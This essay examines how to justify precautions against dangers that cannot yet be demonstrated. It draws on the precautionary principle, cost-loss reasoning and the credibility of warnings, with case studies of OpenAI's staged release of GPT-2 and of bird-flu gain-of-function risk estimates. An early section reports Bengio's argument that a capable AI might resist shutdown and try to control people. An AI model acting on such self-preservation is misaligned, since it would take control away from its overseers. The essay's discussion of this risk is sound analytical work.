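# Justifying precautions against a danger that cannot yet be demonstrated

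## Why some dangers cannot be demonstrated, and what makes a warning credible

A speculative hazard is a harm with a plausible mechanism that nobody has yet observed or demonstrated. People who take such a hazard seriously often want a precaution, meaning a burdensome step taken before there is proof, such as withholding a product or restricting who may use it. Other people usually bear part of the burden and want to know why. The reasons given to them publicly are the justification for the precaution, and these can be poor even when the precaution is sound.

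AI developers face this problem. Suppose a company's engineers have built a model that writes fluent text, and they suspect that propagandists could use it to mass-produce false messages, though nobody has misused it yet. OpenAI was in roughly this position in 2019, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. If the engineers announce that the model is dangerous and nothing happens, they look alarmist or eager for publicity. But if they say only that they are being careful, outsiders see a company withholding something without giving a reason.

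### Four obstacles to proof

Often a danger cannot be demonstrated because the harm has not happened yet. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that a very capable AI system that aims to preserve itself would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and might try to control them or get rid of them. Nobody has yet lost control of such a system, so he cannot point to a case. He offers a mechanism and polls of researchers instead, and grants that no one has quantitative models like those climate scientists use.

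In other cases, the test would cause the harm. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the heat might start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread through the atmosphere. They could calculate the risk, but the only direct test was to set off a bomb. A 1946 write-up of the physics found that such a reaction would cool faster than it could spread.

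Some dangers are easy to demonstrate, but doing so would show others how to cause harm. A security researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software can prove it by publishing a working attack, but anybody can then run that attack. Coordinated disclosure partly solves this problem. Researchers first tell those who can fix the flaw, then publish the details after giving them time to do so. Until then, everyone else has to take the warning on trust.

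The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Proof that a danger is real can create such a risk. The risk may come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from a general idea that a capable developer could use, or from the knowledge that something, such as a nuclear bomb, is possible. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard." An attacker has a vast number of ways to do harm, so anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens the search, even if every fact is already public. Even a warning without details therefore reveals something. Staying silent may not prevent the harm either, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is worth having.

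Finally, some evidence would convince people but has to stay secret. An intelligence service that learned of a plot from an informant cannot produce the informant. Listeners have good reason to be suspicious in such cases. In an essay on secrecy in national security that Bostrom cites, Arthur Kantrowitz argues that insiders owe much of their power to the secrets they can see and so have their own motives for keeping them. Letting a few people whom both sides trust inspect the evidence helps somewhat, but everyone else must then trust the inspectors.

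### The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

Regulators faced unproven harms long before AI developers did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent the damage. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that grew out of such experiences.

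The usual example of a weak version of the precautionary principle is the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The usual example of a strong version comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists there called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and said the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. The Rio version is much weaker because a government can honour it and still do nothing, as long as it gives some reason other than uncertainty.

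According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Wingspread clause requires an innovator to show safety up to some threshold, where previously an opponent had to show harm up to some threshold. It says critics are mistaken to read the clause as requiring absolute certainty of safety, which would halt almost everything. Requiring a firm to show safety also gives it a reason to run tests, which it may prefer to avoid if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. One compromise requires those who want a restriction to bring some evidence of serious harm and those who want approval to supply information about the product. Bengio puts most of the burden on those who think advanced AI is nothing to worry about, asking for very strong evidence before anyone reaches that conclusion. A developer that warns about its own model is in an awkward position, since it may have to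 prove to the public that the model is safe to release while also proving to disappointed users that it is not.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel describes what he calls the dilemma objection. Weak versions of the principle look trivial because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking care. Strong versions look incoherent because precautions carry risks too, so a rule against every plausible serious risk would rule out the precaution along with the activity. *Precautions & nature* describes such a principle as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between."

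The charge of triviality is the weaker objection, because opponents of regulation have repeatedly used the absence of final proof as an argument for waiting, and the weak version rules that argument out. The charge of incoherence needs an answer, and Steel rejects several popular ones. For example, a minimum standard of evidence does not help if the precaution's own side effects also meet it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, his own proposal adds two tests. The version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it, and the decision-maker should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

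Even people who agree to be cautious can disagree about which act is the cautious one. An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson concerns a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. With the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the outcomes are these:

| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
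|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −17 if the chemical is added and −12 if nothing is done, so a follower of maximin leaves the lake alone. Minimax regret means minimising the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best choice available in each column. The largest regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so a follower of this rule treats the lake. Neither rule uses probabilities, which makes both attractive for speculative hazards but also means that the scientists' relative confidence in the three opinions does not affect the answer.

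### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot just report the facts and leave the decisions to others. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

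Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The standard objection is that scientists need only report a probability. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is, and so has made the same kind of judgment. His answer does not fully settle the matter, because a scientist who reports "about 3%, and it could be 1% or 8%" leaves far more of the decision to the listener than one who reports "safe".

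In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) argues that scientists judge which errors to risk at stages of research their audience doesn't see. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the exposed and unexposed groups counts as an effect. A stricter standard reduces false positives, where a harmless dose looks harmful, but increases false negatives, where a harmful dose looks harmless. Reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals. Researchers make similar choices when they classify data and interpret results. By the time a regulator reads "no significant effect", somebody has already traded one kind of error against the other, often by following a convention.

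A cruder mistake is to treat "unknown" as "safe". Scott Alexander named it in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that nobody can foresee what AI will do, and that extinction is just one distant possibility among many. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The outcome would be very uncertain, and people would be right to worry. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not be reassuring, since anyone can make the frightening possibility look less likely by adding to the list. His real-world example is the early advice that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, given before anyone had studied the question.

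Cowen is still right that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that keep a society going, so a vivid story of disaster can seem more likely than it is. Alexander's rule that someone with no idea whether a statement is true should give it 50% is also weaker than he suggests. It depends on dividing the possibilities into two, which is as arbitrary as the divisions he objects to in the starship list. Ignorance about a danger doesn't justify calling it safe or giving it even odds, so anyone warning of it has to offer some argument about mechanism or precedent before their number means much.

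### The cost-loss rule

Even a rough probability is enough to apply a simple rule for when to act, which meteorologists have used since the 1920s. Let C be the cost of a precaution that prevents the harm, and L the loss if the harm occurs without the precaution.

| | Harm on its way | No harm on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Taking the precaution costs C in either case. Doing nothing costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at pL. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or

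p > C / L.

A $2 million precaution against a $500 million loss is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.4% (2/500). Ratios of cost to loss well below one half are common in ordinary business. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* reports estimates of 0.03 for raisin growers deciding whether to protect a drying crop and 0.125 for road authorities deciding whether to grit in winter.

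Richardson notes that the rule assumes that a number can express every consequence and that the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average. The second assumption fits poorly when a hazard may come once or never. The table also assumes that the precaution always works. If it would stop the harm only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.8%. Finally, the table assumes that the same party bears both the cost and the loss, but a company that delays a product pays C itself, while strangers would bear most of L.

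The best objection to precautionary reasoning is that the formula would let anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe justify any cost. If the loss rises from $500 million to $500 trillion, the $2 million precaution is worth its cost at a probability of four in a billion. If the loss is considered infinite, as some people would consider human extinction, the threshold falls to zero. The same problem arises in Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however weak the evidence.

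Bengio replies that the AI case does not involve tiny probabilities or need infinite losses. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. If that figure deserves some trust, the AI case differs from Pascal's, though Bengio himself says that such polls alone are not enough to drive policy. A more general reply is to admit only credible threats. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would require scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as its coherence with what we know or its analogy to past cases. This rules out purely invented threats, but a threat can be plausible in Resnik's sense and still be extremely improbable. The strongest reply to "any cost" is Steel's consistency test. Very expensive precautions bring plausible catastrophes of their own, such as a cure that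 comes too late, and anyone who counts the remote disasters a precaution might prevent must also count those it might cause. All three replies leave room for cheap precautions against well-argued threats, but expensive precautions still need a defensible probability.

### Why sound precautions look needless

Suppose the true probability of the $500 million loss is 1%. The expected loss is $5 million, so the $2 million precaution is worth its price. Yet in 99 of 100 such cases, the loss would not have happened even without the precaution, and the money looks wasted. If someone issues ten independent warnings, each with a 1% chance of coming true, the chance that none does is 0.99^10, or about 90%. After a hundred such warnings, it is still about 37%.

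A warning is a false alarm if the harm does not follow, even if it was reasonable when given. Some physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. The fear turned out to be unfounded, but Bostrom judges it reasonable given the information they had when the project began.

Even when a danger is real, a precaution that works may look unnecessary, because it removes the evidence that it was needed. The harm does not occur, and an observer often cannot tell whether the precaution prevented it or it was never going to happen. This is called the preparedness paradox.

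If someone warns of a 1% chance of disaster each year, ten years without one are only weak evidence against the warning, because they are nearly as likely if it was right as if it was baseless. The same ten years would nearly refute a claim of 50% a year, since a claim that high, if correct, would produce ten years without a disaster only about once in a thousand times. When a warning includes no number, listeners judge it by whatever number they imagine, and "this is dangerous" probably suggests a chance much closer to 50% than to 1%.

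In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) priced the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200), so the shepherd boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who respond fall as false alarms rise. In their simplest version, with a precaution that costs very little, the warner does best by staying quiet until the probability reaches about 58%, close to the 60% at which the UK's Met Office then issued early warnings of severe weather. They assumed how the response would fall and did not measure it in real audiences. They advised forecasters to publish probabilities and let each user apply their own cost-loss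 ratio. A forecaster who gives only a yes or a no has to guess the users' costs and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

### What a listener should make of a warning

A listener usually cannot check the number and has to consider who is giving it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the speaker matters. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and that the warner speaks up 90% of the time if it is.

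Suppose first that the warner profits from alarm, perhaps by selling protection against the danger, and would warn 60% of the time even if there were none. The probability that the danger is real and the warner warns is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The probability that there is no danger and the warner still warns is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The warning therefore raises the probability of danger only from 5% to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.57), or about 7%.

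If the warner loses by speaking and would warn only 10% of the time when there is no danger, the probability of a false warning falls to 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The probability of danger, given the warning, then rises to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%.

Two warnings may use identical words and still differ in credibility. The whole difference comes from one assumption, how often each source would warn if there were no danger. The same reasoning explains a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because someone who did not believe the claim would lose a lot by doing it. A loss alone is not enough. A company that delays a product may lose sales but gain more in publicity, and a company that did not believe in the danger might have made the same trade.

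The 90% chance that the reluctant warner speaks up about a real danger needs checking as much as the 10% chance of a false warning, because people who lose by warning may keep quiet. Bostrom notes that serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots, for fear of looking flaky. If the reluctant warner would speak up about a real danger only 30% of the time, the listener's belief after the warning drops from 32% to 14%. With the original 90%, a listener who started at 1% instead would end at about 8% after the same warning. Motives are also often unclear from outside. A listener with the original starting belief who thinks the warner is equally likely to gain or lose by raising the alarm should use a false-warning rate of 35%, midway between 60% and 10%, and would end at 12%.

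Whether a warning's credibility should change a decision depends on the cost of the precaution. At $2 million against a $500 million loss, the threshold was 0.4%, so a listener who starts out believing the danger has a 5% probability should accept the precaution before hearing any warning. If the precaution costs $50 million, the threshold rises to 10%. The listener should then reject the precaution if the warner profits from alarm, but accept it if the warner loses by raising the alarm.

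## GPT-2: OpenAI withholds a text generator in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage a user typed. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a nine-paragraph news story with an invented biologist, reportedly on the tenth try.

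AI laboratories usually published such models in full, as Google had done a few months earlier with a language model called BERT. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four misuses that its researchers could "imagine": misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. OpenAI had not seen anyone use GPT-2 in these ways.

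OpenAI called the decision to withhold GPT-2 "an experiment" and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that holding it back would limit who did so first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

Some of their reasons had little to do with GPT-2 itself. Shevlane interviewed a senior OpenAI employee, whom he calls Cameron, for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis on how laboratories share AI models. Cameron remembered people urging him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He also wanted researchers to start changing their publication habits early, "when it will seem like a big joke", so that they would be ready when it mattered. He had noticed Google researchers describing long, realistic machine-written articles as an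 exciting application, and he wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

### How "not sure" became "too dangerous"

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they wait until an agreed time to publish, so many stories appeared on the same day. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) appeared in The Independent a day later, but none of the OpenAI statements it quoted went that far. Wired used nearly the same phrase, which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described at the time as Wired's interpretation.

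According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, OpenAI's representatives said they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had not been completely sure that it wasn't, and that they were more worried about text generators in general. Headlines turned this doubt about the technology into a finding that GPT-2 was dangerous.

The Next Web blamed both the press and OpenAI. Much of the reporting was careful, but the headlines were not, and OpenAI had sent journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models. Journalists could easily read the ethics half as a description of GPT-2. The decision to withhold the model probably did as much damage as the email. People who hear that a laboratory has withheld its own invention will infer that the laboratory thinks it is dangerous, whatever caveats come with the announcement.

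By November, repetition had led journalists to credit the phrase "too dangerous" to OpenAI, as in The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). A later essay from Arrowsmith Press quotes OpenAI as telling the press that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to make public".

### Objections from other researchers

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, called the decision an irresponsible publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Ryan Lowe described the theory that journalists cover AI more when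 they can call it dangerous, so withholding the model would bring OpenAI attention and make its safety work look more valuable.

The charge was partly right, because OpenAI did want attention, at least for its views on publication. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had "created a loud enough noise" about harmful uses to change how the press and other companies behaved. Wanting attention doesn't show that OpenAI's staff didn't believe in the risk, and Cameron said they had expected the reaction to be awful.

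Shevlane has a better explanation of why other researchers took OpenAI's warning as a boast. A model creates a new risk only if it can do something new, so a laboratory that warns about its own model is also claiming a breakthrough. Academics already resented the credit that company laboratories received. One researcher noted that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard word-prediction test by 0.8 points and added sarcastically, "So it's dangerous now."

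Academics could not check the claim either. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks with nothing resembling a rigorous assessment, and had stopped independent researchers from studying those risks or looking for remedies.

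EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", another name for the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. No software vendor could repair society's vulnerability to fake text. OpenAI had also set no date for publication, promising only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

Others argued that withholding the model would not keep it from anyone dangerous. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that copying it would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. OpenAI had trained the previous model on 8 graphics processors in a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so a copy would require renting about 80 for a month. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford this, but small groups that might build defences often could not. Anima Anandkumar, a research director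 at the chip maker Nvidia, likewise said the decision would hurt students and poorly funded researchers the most.

Yet Howard was unsure whether OpenAI should release the model. "Frankly, I don't know," he wrote. He thought others would need at least a couple of months to copy it, and that people could use that time to prepare. He was also reluctant to make it normal for AI researchers to release dangerous tools without warning.

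OpenAI's defenders mostly cared less about GPT-2 than about the precedent. A review of the year from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, described largely positive reactions among people who work on AI governance, even though the model was not especially risky. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) similarly argued in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, published in Lawfare, that the decision had started a necessary discussion whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. She recognised that a company could exaggerate a danger to excuse commercial secrecy. She proposed that laboratories explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can criticise poor reasons. But outsiders need some access to the system to do this well, which EFF had requested.

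In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley called the release "a useful experiment". He was research director at the Partnership on AI, a consortium that included OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

Trying out a norm while the stakes are low can make people less likely to believe later warnings, a drawback that defenders of the approach said little about. A fire drill avoids this problem because everyone knows it is a drill. OpenAI's announcement combined a rehearsal with a real but tentative warning, and most of the public heard only the warning, which looked like a false alarm when nothing happened.

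### Nine months of staged release

In May, OpenAI called its approach "staged release", meaning that it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch for misuse after each. It also gave selected outside researchers access to the larger models, which partly addressed EFF's complaint.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withholds the rest |
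| May | 355 million | Selected partners get access to larger versions |
| August | 774 million | Two Brown University students publish their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI publishes its final report |

The plan could work only if others cooperated. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full model and meant to publish it. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail than the February post had, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI. This researcher thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that laboratories should be able to take their time without ridicule. Leahy changed his mind at once. (His copy also turned out to be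 much weaker than the original.)

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs in August to show how easy copying was. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Google had given free computing time to Leahy, the Brown students and other such projects, which Gokaslan said was partly to advertise its chips. The start-up Hugging Face held back its larger models until OpenAI released its own. So did AI21 Labs, although it thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk.

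Shevlane calls the result "a partial success". He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded something comparable to the full GPT-2. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish in November.

### What OpenAI found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported the results of nine months of monitoring and experiments. OpenAI's staff had watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no working code and no actual misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers believed media coverage had prompted the discussion, so the warning itself seems to have created a small attention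 hazard.

They concluded that amateurs and moderately skilled programmers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They could say much less about intelligence services and sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources and motive and were the hardest to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

The experiments gave more support to the February warning. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article, had it write the rest, and picked the best results. In one group of readers, 72% found such articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. The researchers later automated the process, with no hand-picking, and asked readers to rate the articles' credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model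 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer that compares each release only with the one before it can always find the next step small. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, but 0.65 points of that gain had come with the version OpenAI had already published in August.

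Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. By November, OpenAI's partners had shown that the misuse it had only imagined in February was possible, though nobody had caught a real propagandist doing it.

Machine-written text was also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a detector that was about 95% accurate on text from the full model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of each kind. It will catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged articles will be human-written. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It published the detector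 to help other researchers, but conceded that propagandists could use it to learn how to escape detection.

### Was the warning wrong?

GPT-2 now has a reputation as a false alarm, which would be fair if OpenAI had predicted an immediate flood of machine-written propaganda. The harm had not appeared among amateurs and spammers by November 2019. The delayed release may have helped, but OpenAI's own report gives a simpler reason. It was still difficult to make the model produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. However, anyone could download a full-sized copy for only about ten weeks before OpenAI published its final report. That was a short test of what amateurs and spammers would do with the model, and hardly a test of what governments and organised criminals would do.

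The Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019) quotes Yochai Benkler of Harvard, who argued that the most damaging fake news works by stirring up deep hatreds over subjects such as immigration. Generating false text at scale would therefore make little difference to most disinformation. If he is right, the difficulty of producing text rarely held propagandists back. His argument applies less well to spam, which depends on volume.

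Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, thinks the forecasts were premature. In a retrospective quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he wrote that well-founded predictions about AI risks do eventually come true, but that forecasters have "a poor record" of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now. Willison noted that by 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20.

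Clark's verdict supports warning about text generators in general more than it supports withholding GPT-2. OpenAI gave no probability, date or scale for the harm, so nothing that happened in 2019 could show its warning was wrong. Because the warning was vague, critics filled in a bolder claim and refuted that. OpenAI could have said in February what kind of misuse it expected, how soon, and what evidence would persuade it to publish.

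Staged release has kept a better reputation than OpenAI's warning. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, notes that some researchers still recommend it but describes how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers, and the model leaked 12 days later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that testers needn't fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

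People who bring up GPT-2 in later arguments usually cite the headline. In April 2026, just after Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, surprisetalk (2026), a user of the technology forum Hacker News, reposted a Slate article titled *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter added it to a list of times OpenAI had overhyped its models. Another commenter (Hacker News, 2026) objected that OpenAI had only called it too dangerous to publish the full model for anyone to download, and that the two cases were not equivalent. This commenter still attributed more certainty to OpenAI than it had expressed in 2019.

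## Gain-of-function research: the bird flu papers and the risk estimates

OpenAI never said how likely it thought misuse of GPT-2 was, but scientists on both sides of the dispute over gain-of-function research on viruses published probabilities. Their figures differed by a factor of about 40 million.

Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, gives an organism a new property. Most of it is harmless. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, count synthetic insulin among its products, because scientists gave cells the ability to make it. The controversy is about the small part of the field in which researchers make a dangerous microbe spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. They hope this will show which natural changes to watch for and help them prepare vaccines. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United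 States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that the phrase's double meaning complicated American policy and public debate for a decade.

### The ferret papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Most of those infected had probably caught it from birds. The virus did not spread from person to person, but scientists worried that it might evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

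Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Doherty and Thomas (2012), in *Dangerous for ferrets*, recalled that the result was the main topic of conversation there. When the two groups submitted their papers to Science and Nature, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board advises on legitimate research that others could misuse. Its chair, Paul Keim, said he could not think of a scarier pathogen. In late 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would help someone misuse the research, though it had no legal power to enforce this.

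Fouchier then gave a milder account at a meeting of microbiologists in early 2012. He said the virus spread less readily between ferrets than seasonal flu does, and pointed out that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, complained that this "is not what was in the paper".

The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a virus can be very dangerous and still spread less well than seasonal flu. But listeners had some reason to discount both, because Fouchier gave the alarming account when he was presenting a discovery and the reassuring one when he was trying to get it published.

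In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They maintained that the work was safe and important, but said they were pausing because of the "intense public debate" and to allow time to find solutions. The pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that year.

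### The accidents of 2014

The board had worried mainly about misuse. In 2014 attention turned to accidents, after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported several lapses. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples they believed were inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. None of the lapses involved an enhanced virus, but they happened at laboratories that should have been among the most careful in the country.

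That July, scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks" and benefits. Relias Media's *Lab incidents divide scientists on research on potential pandemic agents* quotes the group's warning that an accidental infection could start outbreaks that would be "difficult or impossible to control". A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. It added that because research results are often unexpected, risk-benefit analyses "are difficult to assess accurately".

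In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. It affected 18 NIH projects at first.

### Two estimates of the same risk

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and tried to quantify the danger. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they called their calculation illustrative and invited others to challenge it.

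They began with infections in American laboratories that handle the most tightly controlled pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, workers caught four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels. The record covered 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The true rate for level 3 laboratories was probably higher, because the 2,044 included laboratories at other levels.

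Next came the chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak nobody could contain. Published models put this between 5% and 60% for a flu virus that spreads easily. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year was therefore between

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics had, when that population was about 7 billion. They assumed that the virus would kill between 1% of the people it infected, if it had become much weaker, and 60%, as in recorded human cases of H5N1. These factors give between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The published range was 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not match the article's own factors. Multiplying the recalculated death tolls by the chance of a pandemic gives an average of about 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year,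 although almost every laboratory-year would have none.

Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that the infection rate came from a mixture of laboratories and ignored the precautions in his own. His staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets. They were vaccinated against H5N1, and after any suspected exposure they would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. He also noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started from fewer than one infection per 70,000 person-years and reduced the risk for each precaution.

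| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Fouchier's figure is lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year in US records | 0.2% | 0.014% (ten workers) | 14 |
| Better containment and training | no adjustment | divides by 10 | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infection | no adjustment | prevents 65% | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | no adjustment | prevent 80% | 5 |
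| An infection spreads widely | 5–60% | starts from 5–60% | 1 |
| Treated, vaccinated workers shed less virus | no adjustment | divides by 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | divides by 100 | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | no adjustment | divides by 2 | 2 |
| **Result per laboratory-year** | **100 to 1,200 in a million** | **2.5 to 30 in a trillion** | **about 40 million** |

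Fouchier concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk negligible, given that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

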